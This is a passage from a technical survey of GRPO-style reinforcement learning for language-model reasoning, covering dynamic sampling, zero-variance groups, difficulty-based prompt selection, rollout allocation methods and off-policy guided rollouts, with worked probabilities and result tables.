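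The researchers also disagree about why larger groups help. Wu, Ma and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to a less noisy update, whereas Liu, Lu and colleagues emphasize exploration, as do Cheng and colleagues. The experiment with 256 and 64 rollouts rules out a better baseline as the main cause but leaves both explanations open. A further run could generate 256 rollouts and update on 64 of them, chosen to include the rare successes and reweighted to correct for that choice. If it matched the run that used all 256, exploration would be the better explanation.

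## Discarding prompts whose answers all score the same

Larger groups leave fewer prompts without a reward signal, but many remain at the group sizes most projects use. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports results for three Qwen3 base models trained with ordinary GRPO on 256 prompts per update and eight rollouts per prompt. Over the first 200 updates, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) produced both right and wrong answers in about 34% of its groups, and the two larger models did so in 44% to 49% of theirs. Just over three-fifths of the smallest model's groups contained only wrong answers. The larger models' zero-variance groups were more often entirely correct.

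### Dynamic sampling

A common remedy is to throw these groups away and sample more prompts. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, call this dynamic sampling. It is one of the changes to GRPO that make up their method, and it works as a loop:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample G rollouts for each from the current policy.
2. Count the correct answers in each group. Drop the group if the count is 0 or G, and otherwise add it to a buffer.
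3. If the buffer holds too few groups for a full batch, go back to step 1 with new prompts.
4. Once the buffer is full, compute the advantages and update the model.

DAPO uses 512 prompts per batch and 16 rollouts per prompt. If 45% of groups contain both correct and incorrect answers, the first round of sampling adds about 230 groups to the buffer, the second brings the total to about 460, and the third takes it past 512. The update then requires 24,576 rollouts instead of 8,192. The filter looks only at how many answers are correct. DAPO also penalizes overlong answers, so 16 correct answers can have different rewards, but the filter still drops their group.

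The share of groups that survive is the chance of a mixed group:

| Success rate | Kept at G = 8 | Kept at G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% or 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 5% or 95% | 33.7% | 56.0% |
| 10% or 90% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 20% or 80% | 83.2% | 97.2% |
| 50% | 99.2% | almost 100% |

At a success rate of 1%, the loop samples 13 prompts on average for every group of eight that it keeps.

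### DAPO's own ablation

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B and added their changes one after another. The scores are averages over 32 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem.

| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| + no loss on truncated answers | 36% |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + gradual penalty for overlong answers | 41% |
| + loss averaged over tokens, not answers | 42% |
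| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

Dynamic sampling has the largest gain, at eight points, but the table doesn't show what it would achieve alone. Each row measures the effect of a change added to all the earlier ones, and the researchers published only one order. If dynamic sampling and the higher clipping limit helped only in combination, whichever was added second would get all the credit. The last row also used more rollouts per update than the others. The test has 30 problems, so eight points correspond to between two and three problems.

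Yu and colleagues also compared a baseline with and without dynamic sampling, and published the result only as curves. They report that the run with dynamic sampling reached the same performance faster, whereas the table suggests a gain in final accuracy.

### Is filtering exploration?

The filter acts after the model has written its answers, so it doesn't change what the model tries on a given prompt. If a prompt's success rate is zero, every group fails and the filter drops them all. To learn from such a prompt, the model needs to produce different answers, which a hint might help it do.

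Filtering does not change the chance that a group contains a rare success. If each rollout has a 0.1% chance of success, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing one, with or without the filter. Refilling the batch, however, makes the run try more prompts per update. In the example with three rounds, the run would find about three times as many rare successes per update, but it would also generate three times as many rollouts. If runs are compared at equal numbers of updates, the filter therefore seems to find more rare successes, when the gain comes from extra sampling.

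*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that DAPO gives every prompt the same group size and then drops hard prompts instead of sampling them further. Training then concentrates on prompts of medium difficulty, and the hard ones still give no signal. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which describes training a model at the hundred-billion-parameter scale, tries to prevent zero-variance groups instead of discarding them. Widening the range of sampled answers can produce a correct answer in a group that would otherwise have none, and it reduced the rate of zero-variance groups by 17%.

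### What filtering changes instead

Rollouts with zero advantage shrink the gradient. Zhai and Wang (2026) point out in *Selective Rollout* that the loss is an average over all rollouts in the batch, so these rollouts count in the denominator while adding nothing to the sum. If half the rollouts have zero advantage, the gradient is half as large as it would be without them. The common optimizer AdamW rescales gradients by their recent size, so it probably cancels much of a constant reduction, but less of one that varies from batch to batch.

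Refilling also makes the update less noisy, because an average over 512 mixed groups has about a third less random error than one over 230. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) left refilling out of their experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* because they considered it similar to using a larger batch.

If the objective includes a KL penalty, a zero-variance group still affects training. Its reward term vanishes but the penalty remains, so the group only pulls the model back toward the reference model. When 60% of groups have zero variance, most of the batch has only this effect. Discarding these groups could help the model move toward new solutions on hard prompts, but it could also reduce variety on solved prompts, where the pull may preserve alternative methods. DAPO has no KL penalty, so its results can't reflect either effect. Cheng and colleagues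 excluded zero-variance groups from the KL and entropy terms and still saw instability on hard problems when the model sampled rare successes.

Filtering also creates a curriculum automatically. Zhang and Stratos (2026) explain in *ReNCE* that a prompt rejected now may pass the filter later, so training leaves out the hardest prompts early and the easiest ones towards the end.

When the model has solved a prompt, the filter's effect is to replace it with another. The model still trains on nearly solved prompts, because a prompt with a success rate of 95% passes the filter a third of the time. Refilling the batch may even increase this training by collecting more groups with a single failure.

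### Training with and without the filter

Mohri, Globerson and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on the DAPO dataset with and without the dynamic sampling filter. Both runs used 256 prompts per batch, 16 rollouts per prompt and a temperature of 1. Average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks was 70.6% with the filter and 71.2% without it. Most of the difference came from a collection of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, where the filtered run scored 58.1% and the unfiltered one 61.3%. Adding the filter also lowered accuracy for two versions of the researchers' own method, which chooses rollouts for the update by their advantage and length. They did not test the filter on their 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

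Two other papers used dynamic sampling as a baseline for their own ways of selecting prompts. *LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on mathematics, and *VADE* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on questions about images, with both GRPO and GSPO. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token.

| Study | Model and method | Without filter | With filter | Cost of filtering |
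|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, GRPO | 71.2% | 70.6% | 72 hours instead of 48 |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO | 37.0% | 38.0% | 2.2 times the rollouts |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 45.2% | 45.6% | 2.1 times the rollouts |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 61.8% | 63.7% | up to 3 times the rollouts |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GSPO | 62.6% | 64.4% | up to 3 times the rollouts |
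| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 55.6% | 58.5% | up to 3 times the rollouts |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GSPO | 56.0% | 55.1% | up to 3 times the rollouts |

The filter helped in five of the seven comparisons, but it always required more sampling. When Liang and colleagues compared runs at equal numbers of rollouts, dynamic sampling performed worse than ordinary GRPO. Yu and colleagues had argued that refilling the batch need not slow training, because the longest answers determine how long a round takes. They found that training needed fewer updates, which made up for the extra sampling, but whether this happens evidently depends on the setup. The table's scores all measure average accuracy, so they don't show whether filtering widens the range of problems a model can solve with many attempts.

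*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also found no accuracy gain from dynamic sampling with groups of eight. However, it may have tested a different procedure from DAPO's. The filter it describes can remove the correct answers from a group and keep the wrong ones, whereas DAPO keeps or drops whole groups.

The largest study simply drops zero-variance groups without refilling. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on training experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They fitted each run's accuracy R on held-out problems to a curve:

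$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

C is the compute used and R₀ is the starting accuracy. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, and B and C_mid describe how quickly it gets there. Adding the filter to a baseline similar to GRPO raised the ceiling. The team then built its final recipe, ScaleRL, and removed one component at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Removing the filter changed the ceiling by no more than the 0.02 margin of error, so any benefit in the full recipe was mainly in efficiency. The first result may have depended on weaknesses in the baseline that other parts of ScaleRL also corrected.

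### Stricter limits on easy prompts

ScaleRL also removes a prompt from all later passes through the data once its success rate reaches 90%. Khatri and colleagues reason that once a prompt becomes easy, it usually stays easy. Adding this rule to the baseline also raised the performance ceiling.

*ReNCE* goes further by keeping a group only if at most half of its answers are correct, and permanently removing a prompt when more than 80% are. It also replaces GRPO's advantages by dividing each group into its best-scoring answers and the rest, then training the model to favour each of the best over the others. Zhang and Stratos tested the 50% limit on Qwen3-4B with both their own objective and DAPO's. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

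| Objective | Drop only zero-variance groups | Also drop groups more than half correct |
|---|---|---|
| ReNCE | 58.9% | 63.0% |
| DAPO | 61.8% | 61.5% |

The stricter limit mattered for ReNCE but made almost no difference to DAPO. Zhang and Stratos suggest that mostly correct groups give ReNCE too little contrast, and that normalizing the advantages makes DAPO less sensitive to them. In a group with seven of eight answers correct, each correct answer has an advantage of only +0.38.

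Permanently removing a prompt is risky when its success rate is estimated from a few rollouts. If the model's true success rate on a prompt is 60%, at least seven of eight answers will be correct about 11% of the time, and under ReNCE's rule one such group is enough to remove the prompt for good. With 16 rollouts and a limit of 90%, the chance of removal is about 0.3%. Permanent removal also means that a prompt doesn't return to training if the model later forgets how to solve it.

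### Predicting the result

Dynamic sampling uses compute to generate rollouts that it then discards. Several methods try to avoid this by predicting which groups will have zero variance. GRESO (2025) bases its predictions on each prompt's history. Zhang and Stratos describe its rule as a random backoff, which skips prompts that have repeatedly given no signal but occasionally returns to them.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, use a second, much smaller language model to predict the policy's success rate from the prompt. Their method, DEPO, samples answers only if the predicted rate is between 20% and 80%. The small model trains on the results of each update, and filtering starts after 100 updates. A DEPO update took 126 seconds, compared with 122 for GRPO and 212 for DAPO. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DEPO raised average accuracy from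 37.9% to 39.4%, close to the 39.8% of full DAPO. When DEPO replaced dynamic sampling inside DAPO, accuracy reached 40.3%.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the prompts they exclude would have given mixed groups. With their eight rollouts, a prompt with a 10% success rate would do so 57% of the time. A wrong prediction can also last, because an excluded prompt produces no answers and so provides no direct evidence that the policy has learned to solve it. The small model's prediction for that prompt can then improve only through what the model learns from other prompts.

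VADE deals with this problem by keeping its estimates uncertain. For each prompt it stores a count of correct answers, α, and a count of wrong ones, β. Before each update it draws a random guess p̃ from the distribution Beta(α + 1, β + 1) and selects the prompts with the highest values of

$$\tilde p\,(1-\tilde p)^2$$

This score is highest at a success rate of one third. If all eight attempts at a prompt have failed, the guessed success rate still exceeds 20% about 13% of the time. The method also reduces old counts by 80% each time it uses the prompt and by 0.1% at each update that doesn't use it. After 250 updates without a new attempt, the chance of a guess above 20% rises to about 20%.

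When Hu and colleagues removed this randomness and chose prompts by their average estimates, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 64.8% to 63.3%. Keeping only the latest result lowered it to 63.1%. The full method beat dynamic sampling in three of four settings with about a third of the rollouts, although it needs an initial pass over the dataset. The method explores in the ordinary sense, but it searches for useful prompts rather than new ways to solve them.

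LEEPS reserves part of each batch for prompts that are new or whose last group had zero variance, because these may become useful as the model improves. It ranks them by the success rates of similar prompts, measuring similarity with the model's internal representations, and lowers a prompt's rank each time that prompt is tried. It adjusts the size of the reserved part so that a target share of the batch, such as 90%, is expected to have mixed scores. With the same number of rollouts as GRPO, LEEPS raised average accuracy from 37.0% to 39.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 45.2% to 47.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Choosing the reserved prompts at random gave 37.5% and 45.9%.

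When a model acts over many steps, a trainer can also predict partway through the rollouts whether they will all score the same. Zhai and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based environment. After ten of at most 30 actions, they compared the action sequences within each group of eight and stopped the group if the sequences were nearly identical. In a test on 100 groups, this rule stopped 21, of which 17 had zero variance in score and four were mixed. The rollouts in those four groups all began with the same drawer-by-drawer search and diverged later, so the rule can miss a late change of approach.

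Stopping groups early cut training time by 10.7% over four runs. The success rate on 50 unseen tasks rose by 2.5 percentage points, or just over one task.

### The information in zero-variance groups

RL-ZVP (2025) trains on the zero-variance groups that all these filters treat as useless for the update. It rewards the answers in all-correct groups and penalizes those in all-wrong groups, and it varies the strength of the adjustment with the model's uncertainty at each token. This requires a different advantage calculation, because standard GRPO gives every answer in these groups an advantage of zero, even without a filter.

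The case for keeping all-wrong groups is stronger than the case for keeping all-correct ones. In their study of overtraining, Chen and colleagues updated a model only on all-wrong groups, penalizing every answer, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's. Rewarding all-correct groups makes the model repeat answers to problems it already solves. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall in pass@256 during ordinary runs to continued training on solved problems.

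## Choosing problems by difficulty and dividing attempts among them

Dynamic sampling discards groups without a reward signal and treats the rest alike. Many projects go further by favoring prompts that the model solves about half the time, or by giving some prompts more rollouts than others. Both choices depend on an estimate of each prompt's success rate p, which changes as the model learns.

### The case for a success rate of one half

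A reward r that is either 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the mean of r and the mean of r² are both p. The variance is therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\mathbb{E}[r^2]-\mathbb{E}[r]^2=p-p^2=p(1-p)$$

The variance of a 0-or-1 reward is p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of solving the problem. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5, falls to about 0.02 at p = 0.02, and is zero when the model always fails or always succeeds.

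As Bay and Yearick showed, the size of GRPO's update for a prompt is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, arrive at a similar relation by assuming that all correct answers to a prompt push the weights in one direction, g⁺, and all wrong answers in another, g⁻. In a large group, the prompt's gradient then has a size of about

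$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\lVert g^{+}-g^{-}\rVert$$

If the two directions differ by the same amount on both prompts, the gradient is 3.6 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.02. Versions of GRPO that do not divide by the standard deviation scale the gradient by p(1 − p) instead of √(p(1 − p)), which raises the ratio to about 13.

### What a rare success is worth

A large update isn't necessarily useful. When a model solves a prompt half the time, another success probably repeats a method it already uses, whereas a success at p = 0.02 may contain a method it hardly ever tries. GRPO partly compensates by giving rare successes a larger advantage. In a large group, the advantage of a success is about 7 at p = 0.02, compared with 1 at p = 0.5. But successes are 25 times rarer at p = 0.02, so together they still contribute less to the update.

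The preference for p = 0.5 also depends on how one measures progress. Raising a success rate from 50% to 52% adds two points to pass@1 and leaves pass@64 at nearly 100%. Raising it from 2% to 4% also adds two points to pass@1, but it lifts pass@64 from 73% to 93%. A team that wants better coverage therefore has a reason to devote more attempts to hard prompts than the variance alone would justify.

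### Fixed stages and online selection

In a fixed curriculum, researchers order the problems by difficulty before training starts. In online selection, they measure success rates during training and use them to pick prompts. Easier tasks can also teach the model parts of a harder one, even if it trains on both at once.

*RL Grokking Recipe* tested a fixed curriculum on DELTA, its benchmark of programming problems. One part of DELTA uses a small programming language that the researchers based on an old computer game, so the model can't have seen it in pretraining. Each program must accept or reject strips of coloured tape according to a rule. The curriculum had three stages:

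1. Train on basic problems, such as accepting one exact strip.
2. Train on one of two intermediate families. One asks for programs that match colour patterns, and the other for programs that read the tape as a binary number and compare it with a threshold.
3. Train on the target family, where the program must accept any tape containing a given sequence of colours.

The two intermediate families were about equally difficult. After the pattern-matching stage, the model went on to solve nearly all the target problems, but after the number stage it stalled at a low success rate. Ordering the curriculum by difficulty alone would not have distinguished between the two families.

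Kim and colleagues select prompts online with a method called Pilot-Commit. With 64 rollouts per prompt, an update works like this:

1. Draw 384 prompts, three times as many as the update needs, and sample 16 pilot rollouts for each.
2. Keep the prompts with a pilot success rate between 12.5% and 75%. Postpone the harder ones to a later pass through the data.
3. Sample 48 more rollouts for each of 128 kept prompts. Surplus prompts wait in a buffer for up to four updates.
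4. Update the model on all 64 rollouts of the 128 prompts.

The method permanently removes prompts whose pilot rollouts are all correct from the training set. To save time, it runs the pilot for each update alongside the main sampling for the previous update, which makes the pilot rollouts slightly off-policy.

Each update uses 12,288 rollouts, compared with 8,192 for ordinary GRPO, but training needs fewer updates. With 64 or 128 rollouts per prompt, GRPO used 1.5 times as many rollouts in total to reach the same average accuracy on models with 1.5, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and 1.9 times as many on a 14-billion-parameter model. With 16 rollouts per prompt, the ratio was only 1.0 to 1.4 because the pilot used half of each prompt's rollouts.

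The threshold results only weakly support the idea that p = 0.5 is best. Removing the upper limit made no clear difference to final accuracy. Removing the lower limit or raising it to 37.5% hurt accuracy slightly. Avoiding prompts with almost no successes seems to matter more than choosing prompts with p near 0.5.

A prompt needs at least two successes in 16 attempts to pass the pilot. A prompt with a 2% success rate has only a 4% chance of passing, compared with 99% for a prompt with a 50% success rate. Pilot-Commit therefore postpones the prompts on which a success might be most novel. Permanently removing solved prompts is also risky. In an ordinary GRPO run, 18.8% of the prompts that were fully solved in the second pass were no longer fully solved in the third. In Kim and colleagues' test, though, removal reduced the resources used per update by 23% and left peak accuracy almost unchanged.

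### A task with five steps

Suppose that a task has five steps, that the model gets each one right 10% of the time, and that the checker sees only the final result. The success rate for the whole task is

$$0.1^5=0.00001$$

or one success in 100,000 rollouts on average. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* calls this exponential decline the "Multiplicative Barrier". A group of eight contains a success 0.008% of the time, and a budget of 10,000 rollouts has less than a 10% chance of producing even one.

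If the model instead practises each step as a separate task with its own checker, 57% of groups of eight are mixed at p = 0.1, so learning can start at once. Dividing the same 10,000 rollouts equally gives each of the five steps 2,000. If this practice raises the success rate on every step to 50%, the model completes the whole task 3.1% of the time, and 22% of groups of eight attempts at the whole task are mixed. At 80% per step, it completes the whole task 33% of the time.

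This calculation assumes that the model can combine the steps it has learned. It must recognize which step comes next and carry it out as reliably on its own earlier output as on a clean practice problem. If it could do each step correctly 80% of the time but put the steps in the right order in only 1% of attempts, its success rate would be 0.33%. Someone also has to know what the steps are and write a checker for each, which is easier for puzzles than for research mathematics.

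### Easier tasks as a way past zero

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested the idea on a search problem. Each graph has a central node with several branches, and the model must list the nodes on the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The target task, written here as 10×10, has ten branches of ten nodes each. The untrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was never observed to solve it.

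Ordinary training on these graphs earned no reward, and neither did three methods that change the reward or the objective. Two score individual steps by sampling completions from each intermediate point, so all the steps get the same low score if every completion fails. The third encourages the model to succeed at least once in several attempts, but its large penalties for failure made training unstable. On small 3×3 graphs, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%, all four approaches worked.

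Prakash and Buvanesh then left the algorithm alone and mixed easier graphs into the training data in equal shares.

| Training graphs (branches × nodes per branch) | Did the model learn 10×10? |
|---|---|
| 10×10 only | No |
| 10×10 and 2×5 | No |
| 10×10 and 5×2 | No |
| 10×10 and 5×5 | Yes, to about 85% accuracy |
| 10×10, 2×5, 5×2 and 5×5 | Yes |

With the 2×5 graphs, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. On a 10×10 graph, tracing two of the ten branches correctly should still find the endpoint a fifth of the time, so the longer branches were presumably also a problem. With the 5×2 graphs, the model learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. The 5×5 graphs required both searching and backtracking, and a model trained on them alone already solved about 65% of the 10×10 graphs.

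That result is better evidence for training on easier versions of the whole task than for practising separate parts. Training on 2×5, 5×2 and 10×10 graphs together, without the 5×5 ones, would better test whether the model can combine parts it has practised separately. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available level of difficulty, since it is hard to know in advance which one will transfer. Another reason is that, in Cheng and colleagues' experiments with mixed training sets, easy problems kept the model from forgetting what it could already do.

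The experiment used one small model and one type of puzzle, with five rollouts per prompt and at most 1,000 updates. A much larger sampling budget might have produced a first success. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that the gaps between levels had a similar effect on models trained on multiplication problems of several lengths. With a smooth range of lengths, the models progressed steadily from short numbers to long ones. With large gaps, they made no progress on the harder lengths for long periods, then either improved suddenly or stayed stuck.

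### Other routes from no observed success

*What Broke & Why* describes a run that earned zero reward for 156 updates because the task was far beyond the model. In DELTA, Qwen3-4B began in nearly the same position on the target family of problems. It failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems, and ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Its average success rate may not have been zero, though, because 12,800 failures are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.02%.

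The researchers got past this point without easier problems. They first rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed, but this soon stopped helping, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. At 768 rollouts per update, that is fewer than one full success every 13 updates. They then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates and then rose suddenly, until the model solved the whole family of problems.

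This warm-up changes the reward rather than the sampling, so it is evidence that sampling design is not the only way to reach a first success. But on a harder family of tape puzzles, partial credit rose only a little and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

Later work mostly combines choosing problems by difficulty with outside help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find problems near the edge of the model's ability, and adds a little guidance from a teacher so that some attempts succeed. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports that a teacher-guided curriculum on 128 unsolved problems matched or beat GRPO on 2,000 problems of mixed difficulty. In contrast, *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) draws a learning signal from failed attempts, favouring wrong answers in which the model was most uncertain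 near the beginning.

### More rollouts for some prompts

A trainer can sample more rollouts for prompts that are hard but solvable. Most methods for doing this estimate p from a few pilot rollouts, then divide the remaining budget among the prompts. They differ in what the extra rollouts are meant to achieve.

HORA, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Spend Rollouts*, tries to find at least one more correct answer on as many prompts as possible. It has an average budget of 32 rollouts per prompt and spends eight on the pilot. If c of the eight succeed, it represents its uncertainty about p by the distribution Beta(1 + c, 9 − c). Suppose that it has already assigned ℓ extra rollouts to the prompt. The value of one more is the probability that those ℓ fail and the next succeeds:

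$$M(\ell)=\mathbb{E}\big[p\,(1-p)^{\ell}\big]$$

HORA repeatedly gives the next rollout to the prompt with the highest value until the budget runs out.

| Pilot successes | 1st extra rollout | 2nd | 3rd | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 10% | 8.2% | 6.8% | 2.6% |
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 22.7% | 11.4% | 0.4% |
| 8 of 8 | 90% | 8.2% | 1.4% | under 0.01% |

Easy prompts get extra rollouts first, but the value of adding more falls quickly, so most of the budget goes to prompts that failed in the pilot. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, these made up 15% of prompts and received 58% of the extra rollouts. Each got an average of 104 more attempts, of which 3.6 were correct. For a prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt, going from 32 to 112 attempts raises the chance of at least one success from 28% to 68%.

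HORA keeps no record from one update to the next, so it treats a prompt that has failed hundreds of times like one that has failed eight times. Giving all the extra rollouts to prompts without a pilot success lowered pass@1 on all four benchmarks and reduced pass@1024 on AIME 2025 from 70.0% to 56.7%, a drop of four problems.

### Allocation by variance

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, want the least noisy update for a given budget. Their method, VIP, has no pilot. It predicts p from earlier results on the same prompt and on prompts with similar text. They derive that the noise in a prompt's gradient is proportional to p(1 − p) and shrinks as the number of rollouts n grows. For RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each answer with the average of the others, the best allocation follows

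$$n-1\;\propto\;\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

within set minimum and maximum values. If a prompt with p = 0.5 gets 15 rollouts, one with p = 0.02 gets about five.

Kim and colleagues treat p(1 − p) as a sign of a strong learning signal, while Nguyen and colleagues treat it as noise that more samples should average out. Both arguments favor giving more rollouts to prompts with p near 1/2. But a noise calculation alone can't show which prompts improve the model most, and it assumes that an answer's correctness is unrelated to the size of its gradient.

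Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, start instead from distributionally robust optimization, which improves the worst-performing group of examples rather than the average. They sort prompts into bins by recent pass@8 and test two methods separately. Prompt-GDRO gives more weight to bins with a high loss. Rollout-GDRO divides the rollouts between bins while keeping the mean at four per prompt. Their theory again gives an ideal number of rollouts proportional to the square root of the variance.

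Despite its name, Rollout-GDRO favoured prompts in a "transition zone", which the model had begun to solve, rather than the hardest ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this zone began at a pass@8 of about 60%, or a success rate of about 11% per attempt if attempts are independent.

XRPO (Bamba, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives each prompt four pilot rollouts and divides the rest over two further rounds. It ranks prompts by how much one more rollout would narrow the confidence interval around their average reward, plus a bonus for prompts with few rollouts so far. Prompts whose four pilot rollouts all fail or all succeed have zero observed variance, so their priority depends on the bonus alone. Before extra attempts at an unsolved prompt, XRPO also shows the model up to two similar problems it solved earlier, with its solutions.

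### Results and the treatment of unsolved prompts

The studies use different models and measures, so their gains are not directly comparable. The results below compare methods at equal rollout budgets, except for Pilot-Commit's, which compares the number of rollouts needed to reach the same accuracy.

| Method | Prompts with no success so far | Result against equal allocation |
|---|---|---|
| HORA | Get most of the extra rollouts | AIME 2025 pass@1024 rose from 66.7% to 73.3% (7B model) |
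| Pilot-Commit | Wait for a later pass | GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many rollouts with large groups |
| VIP | Get close to the minimum | Pass@32 rose in 20 of 24 comparisons and fell in three |
| Rollout-GDRO | Get fewer than prompts in the transition zone | Average pass@8 rose from 62.0% to 67.8% (8B model) |
| XRPO | Get no priority, but see solved examples | Pass@1 rose from 35.1% to 37.8% (1.7B model) |

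The XRPO row shows the effect of the allocation rule alone. The full method also gives a bonus for unusual correct answers, so its total gain does not come only from sampling.

HORA improved coverage in ten of twelve comparisons on Qwen2.5 models and left pass@1 about the same or slightly better. Many of the differences are small. On MATH-500, HORA's pass@256 was 0.2 to 1.0 points higher than GRPO's. The AIME 2025 gain in the table is two problems, which could be chance, because a problem with a success rate of one in a thousand has a 36% chance of remaining unsolved after 1,024 attempts. HORA's advantage on AIME 2025 disappeared with an average of 16 rollouts per prompt instead of 32.

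Wang and colleagues also ran VIP's rule in their own training setup on a 3-billion-parameter model. HORA and VIP's rule performed about equally up to 128 attempts per problem. At 1,024 attempts, HORA solved 70.0% of AIME 2025, ordinary GRPO 63.3% and VIP's rule 60.0%. This ordering is consistent with the methods' designs, since only HORA is designed to find rare successes, but HORA solved just three more problems than VIP's rule.

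Reallocating attempts, like enlarging groups, helps little when a prompt is far too hard. On the five-step task, even 112 attempts would have only about a 0.1% chance of producing at least one success.

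## Guided, borrowed and reused rollouts

When a problem is too hard for extra attempts to help, a trainer can add a successful answer to the group by copying one from a stronger model, letting the policy try again with a hint, or reusing a success from earlier in training. Training on easier tasks can also lead to a first success, but these methods use the hard problem directly.

The added answer gives the group mixed rewards, but it is off-policy, so the trainer has to set how strongly the update pushes the model toward an answer it would almost never have generated.

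### The importance ratio

Suppose a successful answer has a probability of 0.2 when the prompt includes a hint and 0.0001 when it does not. A group of eight rollouts then has an 83% chance of containing at least one successful answer with the hint and a 0.08% chance without it.

The importance ratio compares the probability of an answer y under the policy on the plain prompt x with its probability under μ, the distribution that produced it:

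$$\rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y)}$$

Here the ratio is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. If the trainer multiplies each answer's contribution g(y) by its ratio, the average over hinted rollouts equals the average over plain ones:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[\rho(y)\,g(y)]=\sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y)}\,g(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[g(y)]$$

The hint makes the answer appear 2,000 times as often, and the correction makes each appearance count 1/2,000 as much. For a fixed advantage, full correction therefore gives the model the same average push toward the answer as plain sampling. The pushes are smaller and more frequent, so the standard deviation of one rollout's contribution falls from about 100 times the average to twice the average.

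We can model an update by treating the answer as a single choice with its own logit. If a success has an advantage A of +1 and a failure has −1, the gradient on the logit is ρA(1 − π), where π is the answer's probability given the plain prompt.

| Treatment of the mismatch | Ratio used | Push after a success | Push after an equally unlikely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full correction | 0.0005 | +0.0005 | −0.0005 |
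| Correction with clipping (ε = 0.2) | 0.0005 | +0.0005 | 0 |
| Mismatch ignored | 1 | +1 | −1 |

Clipping affects only the failure, because GRPO stops pushing a token's probability down once its ratio is below 0.8, and this token's ratio starts far below that. Ignoring the mismatch means treating the answer as if the model had written it without the hint. The model then learns 2,000 times faster from each success, but the update no longer follows the gradient of the plain success rate and may reinforce text that makes sense only next to the hint.

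Real answers have many tokens, and GRPO computes a separate ratio for each. If the mismatch is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, each ratio is about 0.992 and the correction hardly weakens the update. If one token accounts for the whole mismatch, that token gets a ratio of 0.0005 and the other 999 get 1, so the update reinforces the other tokens but barely reinforces the step the model was missing.

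A trainer can also avoid the mismatch by computing the gradient on the hinted prompt, where the answer is on-policy. The model then learns to solve the problem with a hint, and it improves on the plain prompt only if that learning generalizes.

### Answers from a stronger model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, put one answer from DeepSeek-R1 into every group. Their method, LUFFY, works as follows:

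1. Sample seven rollouts from the policy and add one correct answer that the teacher wrote in advance.
2. Subtract the mean reward of all eight answers from each answer's reward. LUFFY does not divide by the standard deviation.
3. For the policy's own tokens, use GRPO's usual clipped ratio. For the teacher's tokens, set the denominator of the ratio to 1, leave out clipping, and pass the result through a shaping function.
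4. Compute the gradient on the original prompt, which contains no help.

The teacher's answer is always in the group, but it has less influence as the model improves. If all seven rollouts fail, the teacher's answer has an advantage of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. If six succeed, its advantage is 0.125, and if all seven succeed, it is zero.

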